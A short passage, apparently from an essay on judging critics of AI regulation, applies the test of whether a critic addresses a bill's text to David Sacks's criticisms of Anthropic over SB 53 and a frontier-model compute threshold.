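4. **Does the speaker also address the text?** A critic who identifies a clause and explains how the supporter would benefit from it has given legislators something to examine and perhaps amend. A critic who mentions only the supporter has not.

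David Sacks's criticisms of Anthropic show how much the answers can vary for a single speaker. In October 2025 he accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic had an interest in the rules, and that interest was relevant to whether they would hurt startups. But Sacks, himself a venture capitalist, did not apply the same suspicion to investors who wanted no rules, and he did not say which duty in SB 53 would harm a startup. A year later he asked whether 10^25 operations was still a sensible threshold for a frontier model, which Anthropic could address by changing a number in its draft.
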